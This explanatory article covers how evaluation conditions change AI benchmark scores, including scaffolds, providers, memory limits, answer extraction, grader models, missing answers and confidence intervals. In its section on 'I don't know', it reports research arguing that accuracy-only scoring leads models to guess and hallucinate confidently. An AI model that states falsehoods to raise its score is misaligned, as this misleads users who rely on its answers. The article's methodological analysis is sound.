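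A model that thinks for longer also uses more *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about the length of a short word. Evaluators usually limit how many it can use. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI multiplied its token limit for FrontierMath by ten in November 2025 because models kept running out. It reran only some of the recent, high-scoring models, so a comparison with older scores can mix the two limits. The second version of FrontierMath allows a million tokens per problem. After 660,000, the model has to submit an answer in its next message, and if it reaches a million without submitting one, it gets no credit.

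Some scoring rules limit how much a run can cost. Under the SWE-Bench Pro rule that Sun and colleagues followed, a run that passes all the tests but costs more than $5 counts as a failure.

The number of attempts at each question is also a setting. OpenAI's charts for o3-mini showed the score from a single answer and, in a shaded area, the score from a majority vote among 64 answers. The single-answer score is closer to what most customers would get, since few would pay for 64 answers to one question.

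### The scaffold

When a model works in many steps, software called the scaffold, or harness, determines which tools it has, how it learns about errors and when a run ends. In Epoch AI's comparison of evaluation methods, switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those are 2025 models, and experiments with newer ones have produced conflicting results on how much the scaffold matters.

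Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found very large effects. They tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added two scaffolds made by the models' own developers. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the choice of scaffold decided whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model came out ahead:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
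| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Each score comes from one run per task. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but GPT's 19-task lead in PI is very unlikely to be.

The run logs show some possible reasons. PI sets no time limit on commands, so if a command hangs, the model waits indefinitely. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoids this problem because it usually sets its own time limits. OpenHands causes a different problem by ending a run when the model repeats the same failed action. It ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs because Kimi kept trying to edit a file without supplying the new text. In one case, Kimi had designed a solution, but OpenHands stopped it before it wrote any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

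Liu and Han (2026) were much more sceptical in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13% of task results, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold did better on average than the others.

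A few combinations of model and scaffold stood out. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode scaffold than in the other two. Its replies sometimes hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when that happens. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single tool. Someone who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

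The two studies used different scaffolds and tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, so there is more time for a run to go wrong in a way that a better scaffold would have caught. Other results vary in the same way:

- For two of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the scaffold hardly changed accuracy. The third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in PI than in the other two scaffolds.
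- In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested models on AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 finished in the same order in all three scaffold settings.
- *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, though both estimates are very uncertain.

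A reader who knows only the model's name therefore can't tell whether the scaffold added 1 point or 20.

### The provider and numerical precision

Many companies sell access to the same open models. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied by provider. Many of the differences came from faults, such as requests rejected because too many had arrived at once, empty or cut-off replies, and token limits lower than advertised. Epoch AI's requests to Amazon Bedrock went through another service, OpenRouter, and the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss was lost on the way. The model therefore performed the same whether it was set to low, medium or high effort.

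Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong, which makes unreliable providers look worse than its usual method would. Providers also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models. This is a problem because evaluators want to test new models quickly.

Providers may also run a less precise copy of the model. Storing each of a model's billions of numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its calculations. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B. Their combined quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The six services that used 8-bit versions scored on average 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit reference on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on AIME. The MATH-500 gap is stronger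 evidence because AIME has only 30 problems.

Gao and colleagues also found that a simple knowledge test like MMLU may not reveal this damage. Long calculations reveal more, probably because small errors have more chances to build up. For a similar reason, Moonshot includes AIME in the tests it publishes for checking providers. Providers don't always disclose the precision they use, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published scores and investigate any large gap.

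### Memory and time

Scores on coding tests also depend on the computer that runs the model's code. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. In this benchmark, the model works on each task inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount for each task. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

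Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from exactly the recommended amount to no limit. Across that range, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Extra memory, up to about three times the recommended amount, fixes a flaw in the test. A program's memory use can jump briefly, and if the container has no spare memory, it crashes regardless of how good the model's work is. At three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%. The success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

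Beyond that point, extra memory makes the test easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but successes rose by almost 4, so less than half of the gain can have come from preventing crashes. The rest came from methods that work only with a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing large data-analysis packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the test favors writing memory-efficient code or using whatever resources are available. Both are reasonable things to test, but models can rank differently on them.

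The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving the model five times as much memory raised its score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on such tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched the set-ups.

Time limits create a similar problem, because a slow connection uses up time the model could have spent working. On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues gave Kimi K3 five times the usual limit and DeepSeek V4 Flash nine times, to allow for the speed of the service that ran them. Anthropic has noticed that success rates change with the time of day, probably because its API slows down when busy, but the company hasn't measured this properly.

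### Two scores for o3-mini

Together, these conditions can make a very large difference to a score. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that o3-mini had solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code. OpenAI called the number provisional. Epoch AI ran o3-mini at high effort and got 11%.

Python alone doesn't explain the gap, since Epoch AI's set-up also lets models run Python. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems. An earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested on 290.

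The choice of problems can't fully explain the difference in scores if the larger set includes most of the smaller one. A score above 32% on 180 problems means OpenAI's run would have solved at least 58, while Epoch AI's 11% is about 32 correct answers out of 290. The scaffold and the computing power are therefore the likely main causes, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to separate them. For a customer in 2025, the 11% was probably the better guide, because Epoch AI had tested the version that customers could use.

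Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the larger o3 model also scored lower in Epoch AI's test than OpenAI had first announced. All these scores come from the first version of FrontierMath, which had many faulty problems, so they aren't comparable with current scores.

Such gaps aren't typical of every benchmark. Epoch AI also compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs for eight leading models, one from each developer, and found no statistically significant differences. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's run. The largest drop from the published score was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral's model scored higher in Epoch AI's run than in the published one, which came from a third party.

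This is good evidence that developers weren't greatly inflating their GPQA scores. It can't rule out small exaggerations, because Epoch AI's own scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. GPQA needs no scaffold and little computing power, so a developer has few ways to gain an advantage. Agreement on a test this simple to run is only weak evidence about scores on coding benchmarks or FrontierMath.

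### The same conditions for every model, or the best for each?

An evaluator who compares several models can run them all in one standard set-up or look for the best set-up for each.

Standard conditions prevent one model from winning because its developer spent more time tuning the scaffold, and are easier for outsiders to repeat. For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS ran every model in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that only lets the model type commands. Each task got 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes.

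A standard scaffold can suit some models better than others. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in CAIS's standard scaffold, Terminus-2, and 54.7% when CAIS ran it in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. Switching to Codex raised the smaller GPT-5.4-nano's score by almost 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported. Claude therefore leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points under CAIS's standard conditions but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures.

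The argument for testing a model under the best conditions is that a badly chosen prompt or scaffold hides what the model can do. This matters most when the test is meant to find the limits of a model's abilities, for instance because those abilities could be dangerous. It also matters to customers who will use the model in a polished product such as Codex or Claude Code.

The main risk of tuning the set-up is that evaluators keep adjusting it until the score goes up, even if the changes wouldn't help on other tasks. To prevent this, the International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final run. On a small benchmark, that leaves few items for the final score.

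It is also hard to establish which scaffold is best for a model, because it is not always the developer's own. Li and colleagues found that Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of their three benchmarks. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of them but trailed OpenHands by almost 8 points on the third.

The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know, though the International Network says that every model should be graded the same way in either case. For comparing models, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running each one in several scaffolds and reporting how much the results change. This costs more, but it would have shown readers of the Terminal-Bench 4 results that Claude Opus 5 could score from 30% to 57%, depending on the scaffold. A company that has already chosen its scaffold only needs to test the models in that one.

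## How were outputs marked, and what happened to missing answers?

Before marking a reply, the harness has to find the answer in it. Replies are rarely a single letter. They include reasoning and discussion of the other options, and some stop before reaching a conclusion. Different rules for handling such replies can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

### Finding the answer

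The cheapest method is pattern matching, where software searches the reply for likely answers, such as a letter after "the answer is". It fails when the model's wording differs from what the evaluator expected. For example, a rule that takes the first option letter would record A for the reply "A is tempting, but C is correct". Evaluators can avoid many of these errors by requiring a specific answer format, commonly `\boxed{C}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the final answer.

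Huang and colleagues tried both methods for OpenTWBench, with the same model and the same civics questions. The model scored 20.8% with pattern matching and 93.9% with the box, so the lower score clearly understated its knowledge of civics. Under pattern matching, the model kept writing after it had answered, and the software once extracted the letter W, which wasn't an option. Extraction may not explain the whole gap of 73 points, because the box prompt also included instructions on how to answer, while the pattern-matching prompt contained only the question.

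A required format can also go wrong if the instructions are careless. Huang and colleagues' first prompt illustrated the box with 甲, which works much like "A" in a Chinese list. Mistral-Large-675B, from the French company Mistral, copied the example and answered with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 instead of A, B, C and D, which the harness couldn't parse. In one subject, 827 of the 828 rejected replies contained a real answer written with these characters. The model scored 58.2% and came last. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to ask for A, B, C or D, without an example, it scored 83.9% and came first.

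With the same faulty prompt, Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 replies. The fault mainly affected one other model, whose low score looked like a lack of knowledge. It could therefore distort the ranking, unlike a fault that lowered every score equally. Huang and colleagues now treat an unusual share of unreadable replies from one model as a sign of a problem with the test.

Huang and colleagues also had to decide how to mark replies without a boxed answer. Until October 14, 2026, their leaderboard fell back on pattern matching for these replies. They meant this to help the models, but it marked models more leniently the less they followed the instructions. One model that used the box in 6% of its exam replies ranked two places above another that used it in 95%. They then switched to counting only boxed answers for every model. The switch changed 185 of the 215 published scores, 122 of them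 by more than one point, including 49 by more than ten. The median change was a fall of 2.4 points.

The strict rule can understate how many questions a model answers correctly, because it gives no credit for answers outside the box. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a small model tuned for Taiwan, used the box in only 32.2% of its exam replies. It scores 16.5% under the strict rule and 47.9% under the lenient one. Dividing 16.5 by 32.2 shows that about 51% of its boxed answers were right, so the strict score mostly reflects how often it followed the format. Following the format matters to a company that will feed the replies into other software. The lenient score, which the leaderboard now shows beside the strict one, is more useful for judging how well the model answers questions about Taiwan.

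### Tests and model graders

Some benchmarks avoid extraction by asking for runnable code. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and the harness runs the function and checks the result. Epoch AI allows the function 30 seconds, so a correct but slow calculation fails.

Test suites for code can be too strict or too lax, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found. Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's patch. OpenAI notes that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail depending on the operating system or Python version. An evaluator can catch many of these cases by first running the tests on the project's own fix, since a failure there means the set-up is at fault.

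A model that grades free text typically receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply as correct or incorrect. It can accept 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, which a simple matching rule can't. But it can also accept a long, confident reply that is wrong, even in mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on the score.

The two kinds of grading error don't necessarily cancel out. Let a be the model's true accuracy, u the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and v the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

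observed score = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)u.

Suppose u and v are both 5%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% still scores 50%, but one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%, because it has many more right answers for the grader to reject than wrong answers for it to accept. The gap between the two models therefore shrinks from 40 points to 36.

Evaluators validate a grader by comparing its marks with those of people who haven't seen its verdicts, or with exact rules where such rules exist. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 to mark answers to 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. They checked its marks against simple rules on the 227 questions whose answers are whole numbers. The rules could extract an answer from 70,431 of the models' 95,072 replies to these questions, and GPT-5's marks matched the rule-based marks on 99.31% of those 70,431.

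GPT-5 and the rules disagreed on 483 replies. In 463 of these, the rules had to pick a number out of a phrase or the last line, and they often picked an intermediate result by mistake. GPT-5 accepted 351 replies that the rules rejected and rejected 132 that the rules accepted, but this imbalance may reflect the rules' mistakes rather than lenient grading by GPT-5. When the answer was in a box or stood alone, the two disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 replies (99.96% agreement).

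That is very good, but comparing whole numbers is easy. The check left out the 112 questions with other kinds of answers, such as fractions and algebraic expressions, which are the main reason for using a model grader. It also left out about 24,600 replies in which the rules found no answer. The result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would grade an essay or legal advice.

A grader can also reach high agreement with human markers by approving nearly everything. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a grader that passes every answer will agree with human markers 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used three models to vet draft questions for their test of everyday knowledge, with each question needing approval from all three. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%, so the outcome nearly always depended on the third judge.

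They replaced the panel after an experiment with ten candidate judges. They planted errors in some questions, such as wrong answer keys and facts that didn't appear in the source, and checked which judges noticed. Every competent candidate caught all the planted errors. The judges disagreed only about subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting. Evaluators can test graders of model answers the same way, by mixing in replies they know are wrong.

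### Why answers go missing

Some items never reach a grader, and others reach it without an answer. The cause matters because a missing answer can come from a problem with the model, the test or both.

| What happened | What it usually reflects |
| --- | --- |
| The model refused | The model |
| The model said it was unsure | The model |
| The harness couldn't read the format | The model if the instructions were clear, otherwise the test |
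| The output was cut off | The model if it rambled, the test if the limit was too low |
| Time ran out | The model if it worked slowly, the test if the service was slow |
| The request to the model failed | The test |
| The environment crashed | Usually the test, but the model's own code can cause a crash |
| The evaluator never ran the item | The test |

Customers can learn something about a product from a refusal, even if the model could have answered. A dropped connection has nothing to do with the model, so evaluators can simply rerun the item. Epoch AI normally does this until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. In its FrontierMath prompt, it also warns the model that failing to submit an answer earns zero.

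Cut-off replies are harder to classify, because a higher limit doesn't always produce an answer. Huang and colleagues doubled Qwen's limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens on a set of questions about accounting and auditing law. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, well within the 2.6-point margin of error, and the run took 1.72 times as long. With the higher limit, 130 items that had lacked a readable answer gained one, but 103 others lost theirs. A reply that fits within 8,192 tokens also fits within 16,384, so the higher limit can't explain those losses, which probably came from ordinary variation between runs. Only 8% of the replies that hit the limit were stuck in a loop. More often, the model kept switching between readings of the law, which suggests that the missing answers were due more to the model than to the limit.

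In some tests, declining to answer is the correct response. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify bacteria with invented names. The prompt allowed them to reply "NA" for an unknown species. Of 11,399 replies, 7,526 were "NA", 3,835 classified a species that doesn't exist, and 38 were failed requests or had no result. The best model, GPT-5-nano, replied "NA" 99.5% of the time, while the worst did so 8% of the time. Marking "NA" as a missing answer would have put the best model last.

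In other cases, the evaluator never runs the item. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score also covered 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489, but Anthropic fixed the remaining tasks and ran all 500 for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, mostly because their tests need network access or their software versions are incompatible.

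Leaving such tasks out is reasonable, since no model could be tested fairly on them, but it makes the scores slightly harder to compare. OpenAI's score of 61% for o3-mini, also on 477 tasks, corresponds to about 291 solved. On all 500 tasks, the score could have been anywhere from 58.2%, if the model had failed all of the other 23, to 62.8%, if it had solved them. A two-point lead over a model tested on the full set would therefore mean very little.

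### Counting the missing answers

The same calculation applies to the hypothetical 200-item test from the start, on which model A got 156 items right and 32 wrong, with 12 answers missing. Its developer can report the result in several ways:

- If missing answers count as wrong, the score is 156/200, or 78%.
- If the developer excludes them, it is 156/188, or 83%.
- If nobody knows what the answers would have been, the score on all 200 items lies between 156/200 and 168/200, or 78% and 84%.

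The range needs no assumptions about the missing items. Excluding them means assuming that model A would have done as well on those 12 as on the rest, getting about 10 right. That might be true if the connection dropped at random, but models are more likely to run out of time or tokens, or to express uncertainty, on hard items. If model A had got only three of the 12 right, its score on the full test would have been 79.5%, closer to 78% than to 83%.

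Excluding missing answers can even reverse a comparison. Suppose model B answers all 200 items. It correctly answers 158 of the 188 items that A answered and four of the 12 that A didn't, for a total of 162, or 81%. B did better than A on the items they both answered, by 84% to 83%. But if A's developer excludes the missing answers, A's published score of 83% is higher than B's 81%. Comparing the models only on items that both answered would avoid this, but it would ignore the four extra items that B solved.

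Qwen's results on Taiwan's exams show the effect in a real test. The harness could read 94.3% of Qwen's replies and counted the rest as wrong, which gave a score of 82.2%. Excluding the unreadable replies would raise the score to about 87%. But they were especially common in a group of law subjects where Qwen scored below 87% even on its readable replies, so 87% is probably higher than Qwen would have scored if all its replies had been readable.

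Sorting missing answers by cause helps in choosing a rule for scoring them. If eight of model A's 12 missing answers were refusals and four were lost to dropped connections, the developer should rerun those four. If that isn't possible, it can count the refusals as wrong, exclude only the dropped connections and report 156/196, or about 80%. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the scores can pick the one that gives its model the highest score, so the evaluator should set the rule in advance and publish the number of missing answers by cause.

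### Should "I don't know" earn any credit?

Counting a missing answer as wrong gives a model that says "I don't know" the same mark as one that invents an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. Because developers choose models partly by their benchmark scores, this marking also favors models that hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that greater ability won't fully solve this, because some questions can't be answered.

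The argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is greater than 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a model that wants the highest score should answer only above that threshold. Under ordinary accuracy L is 0, and so is the threshold. Even a blind guess is worth making, since on a four-option question it earns a quarter of a point on average.

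An evaluator who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t can set the penalty for a wrong answer at L = t/(1 − t). Giving "I don't know" a credit of t, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

| Marking rule | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Worth answering if more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% sure |
| Net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% sure |
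| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% sure |
| Credit for not answering | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 75% sure |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% sure |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some human exams have long had penalties for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, formerly, the American SAT. Such penalties are rare in AI benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply might get 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". Anthropic has reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

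Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This confidence measure is useful but doesn't penalise wrong answers themselves, so a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would get a perfect result on it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. Two of the company's models got these results:

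| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points lower than o4-mini's, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers. Its net score is −4.8, compared with −56.2 for o4-mini. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which is higher than both.

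Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice and compares the two answers. If they are consistent, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says it doesn't know. Here are the accuracy and net score of four models with and without this check, as a share of the maximum:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
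| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's models is caused by that incentive.

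Kalai and colleagues would keep accuracy but propose "open rubrics", which tell the model in the prompt how errors count, so that it can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they do. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still overconfident. All four scored below zero without the check at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

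There is still a good case for plain accuracy. It is simple, it allows comparisons with older scores, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how bad an error is, which depends on the use. A wrong answer about a lift's load limit can kill someone, while a programmer who tests every patch may lose only a few minutes to a bad one. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so a test without a stated penalty for errors is closer to normal use. Marking replies as right, wrong or unanswered also leaves no suitable category for a hedged answer such as "I'm not certain, but probably 1912".

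Accuracy is also a fairer measure of knowledge if the prompt tells every model to guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower before because it left more questions unanswered. Its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%, so the instruction suits a test of knowledge much better than a product.

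Benchmarks can serve both purposes by publishing the shares of right, wrong and unanswered items, as in the table for the two OpenAI models. Readers can then apply a penalty that fits their own use. With those figures, o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.08 of the credit for a right one.

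## How much of a score is chance?

Even when the model, settings and marking rule stay the same, the score depends partly on luck. Models often answer the same item differently on different runs, so a rerun gives a slightly different score. The score also depends on which items the benchmark's makers happened to pick, because the model might have scored higher or lower on other items that were just as good.

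A score varies by chance because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and because the benchmark could have used different questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise. Data noise exists even for models that never change their answers. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. On another 100 questions, each model's score would typically move by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better.

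### Why answers vary from run to run

A language model writes one token at a time, and at ordinary temperatures it picks each token partly at random. A different word early in a reply can lead to a different line of reasoning. Agents work in many steps with tools, so their runs have even more chances to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open coding models in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

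Scores can vary even at a temperature of 0, when the model always picks the most probable token. At that temperature, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. This happens because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the calculations. Willison (2025) describes research from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that outputs vary mainly because the batch size changes with how busy the server is. Tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally probable, and the rest of the reply then builds on the new token.

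Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. In one example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0% on the hardest item to 100% on the easiest. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always passes the items where its chance was above 50% and always fails the others. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance due to the choice of items, because the model's chance of being right is now either 0% or 100% on every item. Averaging over more runs could have reduced the variation between runs, but it can't reduce the added variance.

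Temperature can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview, another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0 in the same scaffold.

### The margin of error on one score

If each item is marked right or wrong and the items are independent, the standard error of a score is

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score and n is the number of items. On the hypothetical 200-item test, model A scored 78%, so its standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/200), or about 2.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here is from about 72% to 84%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.

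The margin shrinks slowly as a test gets longer, and halving it takes four times as many items. These are the approximate margins for a model that scores 80%:

| Benchmark | Items | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 30 | ±14 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±6.1 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | ±5.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±3.5 points |
| MMLU | 14,079 | ±0.7 points |

The formula doesn't work well near 0% or 100%. It gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, although a short test can't rule out rare failures. The formula also assumes that the items are a random sample, which is true of few benchmarks. The interval accounts only for chance, so wrong reference answers or leaked items can move a score by ten points without widening it.

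### Which accuracy does the interval describe?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often calculate an interval without deciding what it is for. The items are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so the interval should include only the variation between runs. Generalized accuracy covers all the similar items that the makers could have used, so its interval must also allow for the choice of items.

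If model A gave identical answers on every run, its benchmark accuracy would be 78% with no margin of error, but its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 72% to 84%. The narrow interval is enough for someone who cares only about those 200 items, as with a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance, but judging how the model handles tax questions in general requires the wide interval. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

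Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a short multilingual version of MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond, the statistical methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. The usual formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, because it includes chance variation in which items the makers chose. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but running each item several times made them narrower, and a *generalized linear mixed model* made them narrower still.

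Evaluators who use a mixed model assume that each AI model has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and that the chance of a right answer depends on both. They treat the items as a sample from a wider population and estimate their difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which a plain average doesn't use. The gain in precision over a plain average depends on these assumptions being roughly true, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

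The method also estimates how hard each item is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for them. Either models and people have trouble with different questions, or the labels are wrong.

Mixed models can also separate the two sources of chance, variation between questions and variation between runs of the same question. The AI models NIST examined averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. More runs would therefore steady the score more on the logic task than on the table task, which needs more questions.

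### Comparing two models

Model B got 162 of the same 200 items right, or 81%, so it leads model A by 3 points. If the models had taken different tests, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. That is about 4 points, so the 95% margin would be about 7.9 points.

But they answered the same items, and both models will tend to find the same items hard. A *paired comparison* uses this by looking at the difference on each item. The models agree on 170 of the 200 items, with 144 that both got right and 26 that both got wrong. Those items don't help to show which model is better. Of the other 30, B alone got 18 right and A alone got 12. With b for the first number and a for the second, the formula is

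standard error of the difference = √(b + a − (b − a)²/n) / n.

If model B alone is right on 18 items of a 200-item test and model A alone is right on 12, B leads by 3 points. The standard error of that lead is about 2.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 5.4 points, or −2.4 to +8.4. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time, as it would in 30 coin tosses. At the same rate of disagreement, a 3-point lead would be statistically significant only with about 640 items or more.

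The overall scores don't show which items each model solved. If B had solved everything that A solved and six more items, the scores would still be 78% and 81%, but the margin of error on the difference would be only about 2.4 points, so the lead would probably be real.

Readers seldom get the item-by-item results needed to calculate the standard error of a paired difference. But across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that on many benchmarks it is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, these are 2.7 and 2.9 points. So, as a rule of thumb, a lead of less than about twice one model's standard error could easily be chance.

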